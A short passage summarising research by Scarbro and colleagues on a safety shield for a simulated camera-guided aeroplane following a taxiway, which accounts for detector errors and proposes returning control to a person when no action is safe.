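Scarbro and colleagues tested the method on a simulated aeroplane that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway and can go left, right or straight ahead. Their shield made unsafe states less likely than a shield that assumes perfect perception. They calculated the overall risk with a finite model that represents the camera and detector by a table of how often the detector confuses one state with another. Sometimes the set of possible states is so large that no action is safe in all of them. They suggest that the aeroplane should then stop operating autonomously or return control to a person.
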